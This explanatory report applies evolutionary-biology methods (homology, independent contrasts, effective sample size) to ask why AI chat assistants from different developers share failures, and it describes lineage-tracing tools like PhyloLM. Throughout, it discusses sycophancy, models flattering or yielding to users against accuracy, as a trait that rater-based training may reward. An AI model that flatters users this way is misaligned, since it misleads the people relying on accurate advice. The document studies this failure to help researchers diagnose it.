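# Convergent evolution and the failures that recur across AI models

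## What biologists infer when unrelated species share a trait

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) both descend from four-legged land animals, and both evolved a streamlined body like a shark's. Biologists since Darwin have read such cases as evidence that natural selection produced the trait. Chat assistants from different companies show what looks like a similar pattern. They share failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or yield to the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. If models from five companies all flatter their users, whether each model provides separate evidence about how training works or repeats the same evidence depends on how independent the models are. Biologists have long worked on that kind of question.

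Two species share a trait by *homology* when both inherited it from a common ancestor. Similarity with any other history is called *homoplasy*. *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* (Speed and Arbuckle, 2016) explains that homoplasy includes both convergence and reversal, where a lineage returns to an older form. The same organ can be both homologous and convergent. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* points out that "unrelated" is imprecise, since on the standard view all life on Earth is related. The important question is whether the last common ancestor already had the trait.

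An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because of what it did for the organisms that had it. That history is hard to observe, but convergence can provide evidence of it. Wu, Wang and Xu (2020), in *Convergent adaptive evolution*, describe the usual inference that when several groups independently evolve the same trait under the same or similar pressures, the trait is probably adaptive in that environment. The inference requires both separate origins and similar pressures.

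### Lizards on four islands

A prominent example is *Anolis*, a genus of mostly tree-living lizards, on the four large islands of the Greater Antilles: Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. The islands have similar climates and ecology, and anoles began to colonise them about 40 million years ago, according to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*. On each island the lizards split into many species, which fall into a few body types, called ecomorphs, associated with particular parts of the habitat. Science Codex's *Lizards show evolution is predictable* lists some of the matches. Puerto Rico and Jamaica each have a giant that lives in the crowns of trees. Cuba and Puerto Rico have twig specialists, Hispaniola and Jamaica have lizards of the trunk and ground, and Hispaniola and Cuba have grass specialists.

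In *Contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of Island Lizards*, Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998) tested the opposite expectation, that accidents of history should send repeated radiations in different directions even from similar starting points. They measured the lizards' bodies and found the same set of specialists on all four islands. This alone does little to show that the specialists evolved independently on each island, because each body type could have evolved once and then reached the other islands, either across the water or on land that later broke apart.

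The two histories would produce different family trees. If twig lizards evolved once and spread, those from every island should sit together on one branch. If they evolved separately on each island, a twig lizard's closest relatives should include lizards of other body types from its own island, with twig lizards from other islands more distantly related. The tree that Losos and colleagues built pointed to separate origins on each island. A caption in Why Evolution Is True's *Don't know your past, don't know your future* gives two or more independent origins for each ecomorph, so even this prominent example rests on a handful of events per body type.

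Picking out look-alikes by eye can mislead. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues warned in *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis* that a group with many species will produce plenty of similar pairs by chance alone. They therefore compared whole faunas, measuring 100 of the 119 anole species on the four Greater Antillean islands. Mahler told UC Davis that, with few exceptions, each species on an island has a match on the others. *Replaying The Tape Of Life*, a 2013 post on the anole research blog Anole Annals, describes the resemblance as much closer than chance would produce, though not exact.

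*Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013) uses an adaptive landscape to explain convergence among island lizards. Each point on the landscape is a possible body form, and its height is how well that form does in its environment. If the four islands have peaks in the same places, lineages that climb will arrive at the same forms.

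Even among Caribbean anoles, cases of convergence are independent origins, not species. Much of the anoles' diversity lies within the ecomorphs, and *Adaptation, speciation, and convergence* reports groups with as many as 14 ecologically similar species on a single island. Those 14 species inherited their body type from one ancestor, so they count as one origin.

### Why recurrence alone is not proof

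Losos, who led the 1998 work, later set out the standard list of cautions in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint* (2011). He still holds that selection often causes convergence among species in similar environments, but he argues that convergence alone does not show adaptation, because several other processes can also produce it.

Unrelated species can share a trait by chance. Losos cites a 2008 simulation by the biologist Tristan Stayton in which traits changed at random, without selection, and species still quite often became more alike than their ancestors had been. Chance convergence is especially common where a trait has few possible states. A position in DNA has only four, so distantly related species often undergo the same change independently. Wu and colleagues describe a review of genome surveys that found no convincing evidence of convergence at single sites, because the control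 species usually matched one another about as often as the species of interest did.

Constraint is another explanation. The number of toes on a salamander depends partly on the number of cells in the embryonic limb bud. Lineages whose bodies shrank, or whose cells grew larger, had fewer cells in the bud, and many of them went from five toes to four. This could happen even if four toes work no better than five. Constraint and selection can also act together, which is harder to spot. If a habitat favours small salamanders, and they become small by keeping their juvenile form into adulthood, they will also keep other juvenile features, such as webbed feet. Selection did drive the change, but a biologist who looked only at feet would conclude that it favoured webbing rather than small size.

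Similar forms may also have different functions. Hawks and shrikes seize prey with a hooked beak, while the Australian shrike-tit uses a similar one to tear bark off trees. Some salamanders with webbed feet can cling to smooth wet surfaces, but many others with the same webbing cannot. A trait may also serve a function well without having evolved for it. Lizards that live on rocks tend to have flat heads, which presumably help them into crevices. *Anolis bartschi* lives on rocks and has a flat head, but it inherited the flat head from tree-dwelling ancestors. Biologists call this an exaptation, a trait that is useful now but originally spread for some other reason.

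The absence of a shared trait is also poor evidence that species faced no shared pressure. Burrowing rodents all had to dig, but different species evolved to do it with their forelegs, their hind legs or their teeth.

Part of the trouble is that biologists define "convergence" in different ways. *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution* (2015), Stayton's later paper, separates definitions that require only a pattern (similarity that evolved independently) from definitions that also require a process, such as adaptation to similar conditions. If the definition requires adaptation, it is circular to cite convergence as evidence of selection. Speed and Arbuckle note that SURFACE, a program by two of the *Anolis* researchers that counts convergent shifts on a tree, is also based on the assumption that convergence results from adaptation. It is safer to use "convergence"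 for the pattern and argue for the cause separately.

A few critics reject such inferences altogether. The systematist Arnold Kluge has argued that evolutionary events are unique, so the white fur of the Arctic fox and the white feathers of the ptarmigan are not two instances of the same thing. Losos replies that biologists can measure what the traits do. If white fur and white feathers both hide their owners against snow better than the ancestral colour did, the cases are comparable in the respect that matters. This seems right, but it means that similar appearance is not enough to make two cases comparable, whether they are white animals or AI models that both "flatter". Someone has to measure what the traits do.

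An experiment can give better evidence of a cause than recurrence alone. Guppies in Trinidad are more colourful in stretches of stream without predators, which suggested that predation affects their colour. The biologist John Endler tested this by moving fish from pools with predators to pools without them, and the transplanted populations rapidly became more colourful.

### Sticklebacks and the variant that was already there

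The threespine stickleback is a small fish found in the sea and in fresh water across the Northern Hemisphere. Marine sticklebacks typically have a continuous row of 32 to 36 bony plates from head to tail. After the glaciers melted, 10,000 to 20,000 years ago, marine fish colonised many new lakes and streams, where their descendants repeatedly lost most of this armour. Many freshwater populations have nine plates or fewer. Biologists have proposed several reasons why light armour might be an advantage there, including scarce calcium, different predators and the benefits of a more flexible body. On its face, this resembles the *Anolis* case, with many more separate habitats.

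Genetic evidence complicated this account. In 2005, Colosimo, Hosemann and colleagues (*Widespread Parallel Evolution in Sticklebacks by Repeated Fixation of Ectodysplasin Alleles*) traced most of the difference in armour to one gene, *Eda*. They sequenced the gene in 10 fully armoured marine populations and 15 low-armour populations. In all but one of the 15, the low-armour versions shared a common origin. The exception was a population from Nakagawa Creek in Japan, where a low-armour version had arisen separately.

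The low-armour populations lost their armour separately, nearly all of them through the same ancient variant. Trees built from 25 randomly chosen genes grouped the fish largely by geography, with armoured and lightly armoured populations from the same ocean side by side. Statistical tests firmly rejected the idea that a single low-armour population had spread around the world and founded nearly all the others.

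Colosimo and colleagues found the variant in the sea, in fully armoured fish at two river mouths. In California, 8 of 109 fish carried one copy, and in British Columbia, 1 of 302 did. Every fish has two copies of the gene, so the variant's frequency was 8 in 218 (just under 4%) in California and 1 in 604 (about 0.2%) in British Columbia. According to The Scientist's *Eda controls stickleback armor*, a fish needs two copies of the variant to develop low plates. If fish mate at random and the variant has frequency *q*, a share *q*² of them will have two copies. That is roughly one fish in 740 at the Californian frequency and one in 365,000 at the Canadian frequency, so the variant almost never produces low plates in the sea. In a lake where selection has pushed *q* to 0.9, *q*² is 0.81, and about four fish in five have low plates. The variant probably arose between two and ten million years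 ago, long before any of these lakes existed.

The number of cases of evolution among the 15 populations depends on the question being asked. There are two cases of the variant coming into being, one in Nakagawa Creek and one for everywhere else. But each separately colonised lake is close to a new trial of whether fresh water favours light armour.

Even with the larger count, it is unclear exactly what selection favoured. The shared stretch of DNA includes genes neighbouring *Eda*, and low-armour populations also differ in salt tolerance, parasite susceptibility and behaviour. When Colosimo and colleagues put a mouse version of *Eda* into low-armour embryos, 3 of the 14 fish that carried it grew extra plates, while none of their 33 untreated siblings did. This is good evidence that *Eda* controls plates, but it doesn't establish how much of the advantage in fresh water came from the plates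 and how much from other traits inherited with them.

Biologists do not agree on a name for this pattern. Fraser and Whiting (2019), in *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence*, call all of it convergence and distinguish three routes: new mutations in each lineage, variants inherited from a common ancestor, and genes that pass between populations by interbreeding. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* treats the border between parallel and convergent evolution as unsettled. This report calls the stickleback pattern *parallel selection on inherited variation*, meaning that similar pressures amplify, in separate lineages, a trait that their common source already carried at a low rate. It falls between convergence and plain common descent. It also makes recurrence easier because, as Fraser and Whiting note, a variant that starts out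 fairly common needs weaker selection to take over than a new mutation does.

### How a company makes an assistant

Applying these ideas to AI models requires knowing where their traits could come from. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training changes in small steps. Training first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, using an enormous collection of documents. It can continue a news report or a forum quarrel, but developers have not yet trained it as an assistant. A *lineage* consists of a base model and all models trained from its weights.

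All training after the base model is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the company trains the base model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In *preference optimization*, raters choose between answers to the same request, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Two methods are common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate *reward model* to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the compared answers, without a reward model. Companies also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kind that succeeded more likely.

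Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to be useful. The model produces varied answers, a score favours some of them, and training strengthens the tendencies behind those answers. The likeness has limits, since models do not breed and engineers choose the score. But reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it can easily amplify a behaviour that the base model shows once in a hundred attempts, but not one that never appears. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, can introduce a new behaviour by example.

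### Five explanations for a shared failure

When several companies' models show the same failure, it could be due to chance, and there are statistical tests for ruling this out. There are five other explanations, and more than one can apply to the same failure.

*Common descent* means that the models share the trait because their makers started from the same earlier weights. Two companies might download the same base model and train it into two assistants that both give the same wrong date for a battle. The error, like the body type of the 14 anole species, has one origin, no matter how many assistants are built from that base model.

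*Borrowing* means that the trait passed between separately built models through shared text, labels or model-written data. When a new assistant gives the name of a rival's product as its own, the most likely reason is that its training data included text from the rival's model. The closest biological parallel is interbreeding between populations.

*Constraint* means that architecture, training objective or the statistics of language leave few other possible outcomes, whether or not anything rewards the trait. Errors in counting the letters in a word are an example, comparable to the salamander's missing toe. Many language models take in text as chunks of several letters, and such models are prone to these errors, though no company rewards them.

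*Common selection* means that separate training processes each made the trait more common by rewarding it or something tied to it. Raters at two companies might both prefer warm answers to curt ones. If warm answers also agree with the user more often, both models will drift towards agreement, though no rater asked for it. The biologists' inference would support this explanation, but it is harder to establish for AI models than for lizards. An island has both twigs and open ground, so biologists can check whether the twig form appears only on twigs. If every company trains its assistants on raters' approval, researchers have no assistants trained without it for comparison.

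*Shared test* means that the failure recurs because researchers tested all the models with the same scenario, judge or setup. A grader that counts every compliment as flattery will report flattery in models from all five companies. Biologists face a similar problem. Losos mentions *Mc1r*, a gene that recurs in studies of dark colouring, and suggests that where researchers look and what journals publish may explain part of the repetition.

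The stickleback pattern also has a counterpart in AI models. Suppose two companies train their own base models on largely the same web text, and each base model gives in to a mistaken user in 4% of conversations. After separate post-training, both assistants give in 40% of the time. The shared text can explain the initial 4%, but the rise to 40% happened separately in each model and has to be explained by post-training. Someone who tested only the finished assistants could not tell how much of the 40% was there before post-training.

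## Testing for selection when the cases are related

Anthropologists ran into the problem of related cases before biologists had any statistics for it. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. The customs varied with social complexity, which Tylor took as a sign that societies generally shift from tracing descent through the mother's line to the father's as they become more complex. The statistician Francis Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889), objected that two cultures may share a custom because one took it from the other, or because both inherited it from the same parent culture. Unless Tylor could rule these out, his 350 cultures might contain far fewer than 350 separate developments. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*. For AI models, Galton's two explanations correspond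 to borrowing and common descent.

One remedy is to compare only unrelated cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes linguists' decades of attempts to do this. One early sample had 50 languages, no two from the same language family or cultural area. The linguist Matthew Dryer noted that three of them (Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai) might belong to one large African family. He also raised the possibility that the whole world is in effect a single area, where some features spread so long ago that nobody can trace the contact. Stricter sampling rules help, but they can leave too few languages for statistics. Picking one AI model per company carries similar risks, because models from different companies can still share ancestry or training text.

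### Forty species and one comparison

Biologists also tried counting coarser units, such as genera instead of species. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) followed, and Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit it with revolutionising the field. Its best-known example has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits, such as body weight and brain weight, change randomly and independently of each other. The ancestors of the two groups separated long ago, and by chance one group has ended up higher on both traits. A plot of the 40 species shows two clouds of points, and an ordinary regression finds a significant slope (*P* < 0.05) from one cloud to the other.

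There is no relationship within each cloud. The slope comes entirely from the difference between the two group averages, and since a straight line can always be drawn through two points, that difference is not evidence of a link. Felsenstein estimated that the number of independent points in the diagram was closer to 3 than to 40. A rank-based test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, did little better (*P* < 0.065). Random sampling doesn't help either. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, 50 species drawn at random from the 200 still provide only as much information as two species.

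Real data can look like this too. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, discusses a finding that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The trend looks very strong across the world's languages. But languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in the Americas and in Australia and Oceania. Within each large region the trend is weak, and in some it reverses.

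Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost at once to the current environment. Such a trait keeps nothing from the past, so each species counts as an independent observation. He doubted that this happens often, and wanted anyone who relies on it to state the assumption openly. Researchers make the same assumption when they treat every chat assistant as a separate case on the grounds that post-training overwrites whatever the base model did.

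### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between species rather than the species themselves. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split. The difference between another pair of sisters depends on other branches of the tree, so the two differences are independent.

To put differences on a common scale, he needed a model of how traits change. He used Brownian motion, originally a description of how a molecule jitters in a fluid. The trait takes many small random steps, up or down with equal probability, and the variance of the total change grows in proportion to the length of the branch. The procedure is then:

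1. Take two neighbouring tips of the tree, with trait values *X*₁ and *X*₂ and branch lengths *v*₁ and *v*₂. Subtract one value from the other and divide by √(*v*₁ + *v*₂), the size of difference that chance would typically produce. The result is a standardized contrast.
2. Estimate the value of their common ancestor as a weighted average of the two, with weights 1/*v*₁ and 1/*v*₂. The tip on the shorter branch counts for more because it has had less opportunity to change.
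3. Remove the two tips, so that the ancestor becomes a tip. Lengthen its branch by *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂). The ancestor's value is only an estimate, and its error has the same statistical effect as some extra evolution.
4. Repeat until one tip is left. A tree of *n* species yields *n* − 1 contrasts.

In an invented example with four lizard species, A and B are sisters, and so are C and D. The branch leading to the ancestor of A and B has length 5, and the branch leading to the ancestor of C and D has length 8.

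| Species | Branch length | Perch width (cm) | Leg length (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 46 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 23 |

Treated as four separate points, the lizards suggest that wide perches go with long legs, with a correlation of 0.86.

The first comparison is between A and B. The difference, A minus B, is 3 for perch width and −6 for leg length. Dividing each difference by the typical chance difference, √(3 + 6) = 3, gives contrasts of 1 for perch width and −2 for leg length. A's branch is half as long as B's, so A's values count twice as much as B's in estimating their ancestor's. The estimates are (2 × 12 + 9)/3 = 11 for perch width and (2 × 40 + 46)/3 = 42 for leg length. The ancestor's branch is then lengthened by 3 × 6/9 = 2, from 5 to 7.

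C and D differ by 2 and −2. Dividing by √(2 + 2) = 2 gives contrasts of 1 and −1. The branches to C and D are equally long, so their ancestor gets the plain averages, 3 and 22, and its branch grows by 1, from 8 to 9.

The two ancestors differ by 11 − 3 = 8 in perch width and 42 − 22 = 20 in leg length. Dividing both by √(7 + 9) = 4 gives the last contrasts, 2 and 5.

The four lizards give three pairs of contrasts: (1, −2), (1, −1) and (2, 5). Under the model each contrast has an expected value of zero, so the correlation is measured around zero. It is 7/√(6 × 30), or about 0.52, which is far from significant with three contrasts. In both pairs of sister species, the one on the wider perch has the *shorter* legs, so all the support for the original pattern comes from the old split between the two pairs.

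The method requires the right tree, the right branch lengths and traits that change as it assumes. Felsenstein acknowledged that biologists would rarely have the first two and had good reason to doubt the third. A selection pressure that lasts through several branches makes successive changes alike, and a shared environment can push separate lineages in the same direction. Some reviewers of the paper found its message "rather nihilistic" and asked for a simple method that needed no detailed tree. He had no such method himself, but passed on an unidentified student's suggestion. Biologists could compare pairs of species, such as two seals, two whales or two bats, whose members are clearly more closely related to each other than to any other species in the study. For each pair, they would record only whether the species with more of one trait also has more of the other. This discards at least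 half the data but requires very little knowledge of the tree.

The student's suggestion suits AI models well. Two assistants trained from the same base model, one with a certain reward and one without it, form such a pair. If one flatters the user more often than the other, their shared ancestry can't explain the difference.

### Traits that are present or absent

Subtraction doesn't help much with a trait that is simply present or absent. For such traits, Mark Pagel's 1994 test looks at how often lineages gain and lose the trait. With the sticklebacks, for example, we would test whether lineages lose their armour at a higher rate in fresh water than in the sea.

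The test compares two models. In the first, the trait and the pressure change independently. The trait has one rate of gain and one rate of loss, and so does the pressure, which makes four rates. In the second model, each rate can depend on the current state of the other variable, so the trait may have one rate of gain under the pressure and another without it. That makes eight rates. For each model, a computer searches for the rates under which the observed species would be most probable, taking account of every possible history on the tree. That highest probability is the model's likelihood, *L*. The test statistic is

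*D* = 2(ln *L*(dependent) − ln *L*(independent)).

The second model has four extra rates, so it always fits at least as well as the first. By the usual approximation, the improvement is significant at the 5% level only if *D* exceeds about 9.5. If *D* exceeds that threshold and the rate of gain is higher under the pressure, the result suggests that the pressure promotes the trait.

Suppose five lineages separately come under the same pressure, and each would have had an even chance of acquiring the trait without it. The probability that all five would acquire the trait without that pressure is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe a similar rule that Dryer proposed for languages. He divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern as significant only if it held in all of them. If it held in four, he called it a trend. With even odds in each area, a pattern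 would hold in four or more by chance 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If constraint gives every lineage a 90% chance of the trait with or without the pressure, the probability that all five have it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so finding it in all five is almost no evidence of selection. If all five lineages inherited the trait from one ancestor that had an even chance of acquiring it, the probability is 1/2, however many descendants there are.

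### When one event looks like many

Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that Pagel's test often fails to account for a trait having arisen only once, even though the test uses the tree. For example, all mammals produce milk and have small bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have either trait. Each trait arose once, on the branch that led to the mammals. Maddison and FitzJohn called this pattern "Darwin's scenario", because Darwin had warned against treating such a match as evidence of a connection. Pagel's test gives a highly significant result for it. The same problem occurs in an "unreplicated burst", their name for a pattern where one trait arises once and another starts to change more often on the same branch. The test then treats the species in the group as repeated evidence for a single event.

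Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why this happens. Let *t* be the length of the branch where both traits arose and *T* the total length of all branches in the tree. A trait that arises only once, at a random point on the tree, falls on that branch with probability *t*/*T*. Two unconnected traits both fall there with probability (*t*/*T*)². If one trait always brings the other with it, only one event has to fall there, and the probability is *t*/*T*. Putting these into the formula for *D* gives

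*D* = 2 ln(*T*/*t*).

For a branch of length 5 in a tree of total length 100, *D* is 6.0. If the tree grows to 1,000, *D* is 10.6, which is above the threshold. Adding species with neither trait is enough to cause this, so a biologist could make the evidence that milk and ear bones are connected look stronger by adding more fish.

Uyeda and colleagues don't think this makes the test unreasonable, because its result reflects more than one coincidence. The two traits arose on the same branch, and neither was gained or lost anywhere else in a large tree. If a biologist had picked the traits without knowing how they were distributed, this pattern would be some evidence that they are linked. But Uyeda and colleagues agree with Maddison and FitzJohn that the choice is probably often biased, because biologists pick traits already known to distinguish a particular group.

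In the example with five lineages, suppose a researcher looks through 20 unrelated traits, each with an even chance of appearing in each lineage. The probability that at least one appears in all five is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. If the researcher reports only that trait, its presence in all five will look like a 1-in-32 event. A similar bias arises when people study a failure *because* several AI models share it.

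Independent contrasts have the same weakness. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two traits that changed independently in two groups of species, and added one sudden jump in both traits on the branch leading to one group. The jump produced a single extreme contrast, like the one between the two lizard ancestors but larger. The bigger the jump, the more often the contrasts gave a significant correlation between the unrelated traits. In their view, the main difficulty is that a set of differences that all arose on one branch is weak evidence that any one of them caused another, whichever correction the analyst applies. They consider this a bigger problem than the statistical dependence between species.

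They propose comparing the suggested cause with a rival model in which something unusual happened once, for unknown reasons. They tried this on an earlier study of muscle in 22 lizard species. In the original analysis, the proportion of fast muscle fibre seemed to depend on how a species escapes from predators, and this explanation had much more support than the alternatives. But it was also the simplest explanation tested that allowed a change on the branch leading to the horned lizards, which are unusual in many ways. When the analysis allowed for separate one-off changes, the escape explanation kept only some of its support, and the horned lizards remained partly unexplained.

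Comparisons of AI models can go wrong in this way. Suppose that four assistants built on one company's base model learned from users' ratings, four built on another company's did not, and only the first four flatter their users. If the eight models were unrelated, flattery would line up perfectly with training on ratings by chance once in 70 times. But the two groups also differ in their training text, their engineers and everything else the companies did differently. The eight models therefore amount to one comparison between two companies, and any of those differences could explain the flattery.

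### The effective number of cases

The *effective number of cases* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a given set of related ones. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2018) cites a calculation by Cécile Ané in which 49 mammal species provided only about as much information as 6 independent ones for estimating a trait's value in their ancestor.

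A simple version for AI models has *n* models, grouped by lineage into families of *m*. Each model gets a score for some failure, and every score has variance σ². The scores of two models have correlation ρ if the models are in the same family and *r* if they are not, where *r* is no larger than ρ.

The variance of the average score is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². Each of the *n* models contributes its own variance, σ². It also has *m* − 1 relatives in its family, each contributing ρσ², and *n* − *m* models outside it, each contributing *r*σ². The variance of the average is therefore

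(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ + (*n* − *m*)*r*).

With *k* independent models it would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ + (*n* − *m*)*r*).

Ané's general formula, which works for any pattern of correlations, reduces to this when all families are the same size and equally related.

Suppose researchers test 16 models in 4 families of 4, and ρ is 0.8. If the families have nothing in common, *r* is 0 and the effective number is 16/(1 + 3 × 0.8) = 16/3.4, or about 4.7. This is slightly more than the number of families because models in the same family are not quite identical. If the families share training text or labels and *r* is 0.3, the effective number is 16/(3.4 + 12 × 0.3) = 16/7, or about 2.3.

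Testing more models from the same four families would hardly help. Even with *r* at zero, the effective number could never exceed 4/0.8 = 5. Adding new families helps more, but the gain is also limited. As *n* grows, the term *nr* dominates the denominator, and the effective number approaches *n*/(*nr*) = 1/*r* from below, as long as *r* is above zero and below 1. With *r* at 0.3, the limit is 3.3. Going from 4 families to 40, and so from 16 models to 160, raises the effective number only from 2.3 to 3.2. Bringing *r* down to 0.1 would raise the limit to 10, so finding models with less shared history can help more than testing many additional ones.

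The formula applies to the average of a numerical score. Bartoszek points out that it doesn't measure every kind of independent information in a sample, and he proposes other measures. The limit is stricter for a trait that is either present or absent, because the number of independent cases can't exceed the number of times the trait changed.

It is harder to decide which similarities ρ and *r* should include. Macklin-Cordes and Round distinguish languages that resemble each other because words passed between them from languages that resemble each other because they developed in similar surroundings. A test for selection has to correct for the first kind of similarity, but the second may be the effect it is meant to detect. Suppose five companies train unrelated models and all reward flattery. The models will then flatter to a similar degree, and a researcher who estimated *r* from that similarity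 would mistake an effect of common selection for relatedness and discount the evidence for selection. The correlations should come from what the models share by descent and borrowing, and ideally from traits that the reward does not affect.

### What each explanation predicts

Even a convincing link between a trait and a pressure doesn't establish the mechanism. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?* (1994) questions whether comparative data can separate selection on the trait itself from drift, or from selection on something tied to it. AI researchers can run tests that biologists mostly can't. Biologists using contrasts have to estimate the ancestor's traits from its descendants, whereas a company may still have the base model and can test it directly. Researchers can also repeat part of the training with a different reward, much as Endler changed the selection pressure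 on guppies by moving them to pools without predators.

Researchers can therefore run four checks: look for the failure in the base model, change the reward, change the training data, and change the test. Changing the data needs care because raters' choices are data and also determine the reward. To change only the data, researchers would replace the documents and example answers but keep the standard for scoring answers.

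No single check can identify the cause of a shared failure. A failure that is already in the base model and does not change with the reward could come from common descent, borrowing or constraint. To separate constraint from the other two, researchers need an *outgroup*, a system outside the related group, which here means a model trained from scratch on different text. If constraint is the cause, the outgroup should fail in the same way, while common descent and borrowing give no reason to expect this. Causes can also combine, as in parallel selection on inherited variation, the stickleback pattern, which would appear as a low failure rate in the base models that rises or falls with the reward.

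| Explanation | In the base model? | Does it vary with the reward? | Does it survive a change of data? | Does it survive a change of test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Yes, if the shared weights are those of a base model | Little, unless later training removes it | Yes, if only the later training data change; no, if training starts from other weights | Yes |
| Borrowing | Only if the borrowed text was in the base model's training data | Little, unless later training removes it | No, once the borrowed text or labels are gone | Yes |
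| Constraint | Usually, and in unrelated base models too | Little; it appears even where nothing rewards it | Yes, if the architecture, objective and general statistics of language stay the same | Yes |
| Common selection | Absent or at a low rate | Yes; it rises when the reward favours it and falls when the reward does not | Yes, if the reward stays the same | Yes |
| Shared test | Possibly, if the base model takes the same test | No consistent pattern | Yes, as long as the test stays the same | No, or much less often |

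## What language models from different developers share

Common descent is the easiest of the five explanations to check. A developer who builds on another developer's base model starts from an exact copy of its weights, and recognisable traces of the original usually remain after further training. Model-sharing sites let developers state which base model they used, but this is optional and unverified. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that some supposedly independent models may be fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. Counting those models as separate cases repeats the mistake in Felsenstein's example of the 40 species.

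### Building a family tree from outputs

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics. Geneticists can compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene occurs in them. PhyloLM treats each model as a population, a short piece of text as a gene, and the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) as the gene's variants. If a model continues "The recipe needs two" with "cups" in 80 of 100 attempts, the variant "cups" has a frequency of 0.8 in that model.

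Write *P*₁(*a*|*g*) for the probability that model 1 continues text *g* with token *a*. The similarity of two models is

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)*P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where each sum runs over all the texts and all the tokens. *S* is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same continuation. The genetic distance is *D* = −ln *S*.

Suppose there is only one text, with two possible continuations, "cups" and "eggs". Model A gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, model B 0.6 and 0.4, and model C 0.1 and 0.9. For A and B, the similarity is 0.56/√(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94, and the distance is 0.06. For A and C, the similarity is 0.26/√(0.68 × 0.82), or 0.35, and the distance is 1.06.

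A text that every model completes the same way, such as "May the force be with", can't be used to tell models apart. Yax and colleagues cut off lines from recent maths and coding tests partway through and settled on 128 of these texts. They had each model continue each text 32 times, which took 4,096 short queries per model. They compared the first four characters of each continuation where necessary, because models divide text into tokens differently.

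A procedure called neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree. It looks for the pair of models *i* and *j* with the lowest value of

(*n* − 2)*D*(*i*, *j*) − *R*(*i*) − *R*(*j*),

where *n* is the number of models and *R* is a model's total distance from all the others. It joins that pair at a new branching point, works out the distance from there to each remaining model, and repeats. Subtracting the totals helps with models that have changed a great deal. Such a model is far from everything, including its closest relative, and a method that simply joined the nearest pair could put it in the wrong place.

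Yax and colleagues checked the method on nine models from the Mistral family, whose developers had disclosed how they were related. PhyloLM reproduced the true tree for the five models with no descendants in the set when it used the maths texts. With the coding texts, it got the branching right but misplaced the root. This is a small test, but the method also mostly recovered the known families among 111 open and 45 closed models.

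PhyloLM placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although different organisations trained them from scratch. Their developers had all used versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Models on the same branch of a PhyloLM tree may therefore share either weights or training text.

Many ancestral models still exist, unlike most ancestral species. For example, anyone can download Mistral 7B, the parent of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha. Neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch, so it shows Mistral 7B as a relative of its descendants rather than as their ancestor. But having the ancestor is a large advantage for studying shared failures, because outside researchers can test it too. They usually can't do this with closed models, because the developers seldom release the base model.

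### Sharper tests of ancestry

PhyloLM's distance from model A to model B is the same as its distance from B to A, so it can't show which model came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, found a quantity that does depend on direction. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants tend to keep some of the increase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths problems and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model has improved only on translation compared with its parent, but on both tasks compared with the base model. Comparing from child to parent shows a loss instead. The method, TRACE-Edge, scores every ordered pair of models by how well the pair fits the parent-to-child pattern, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

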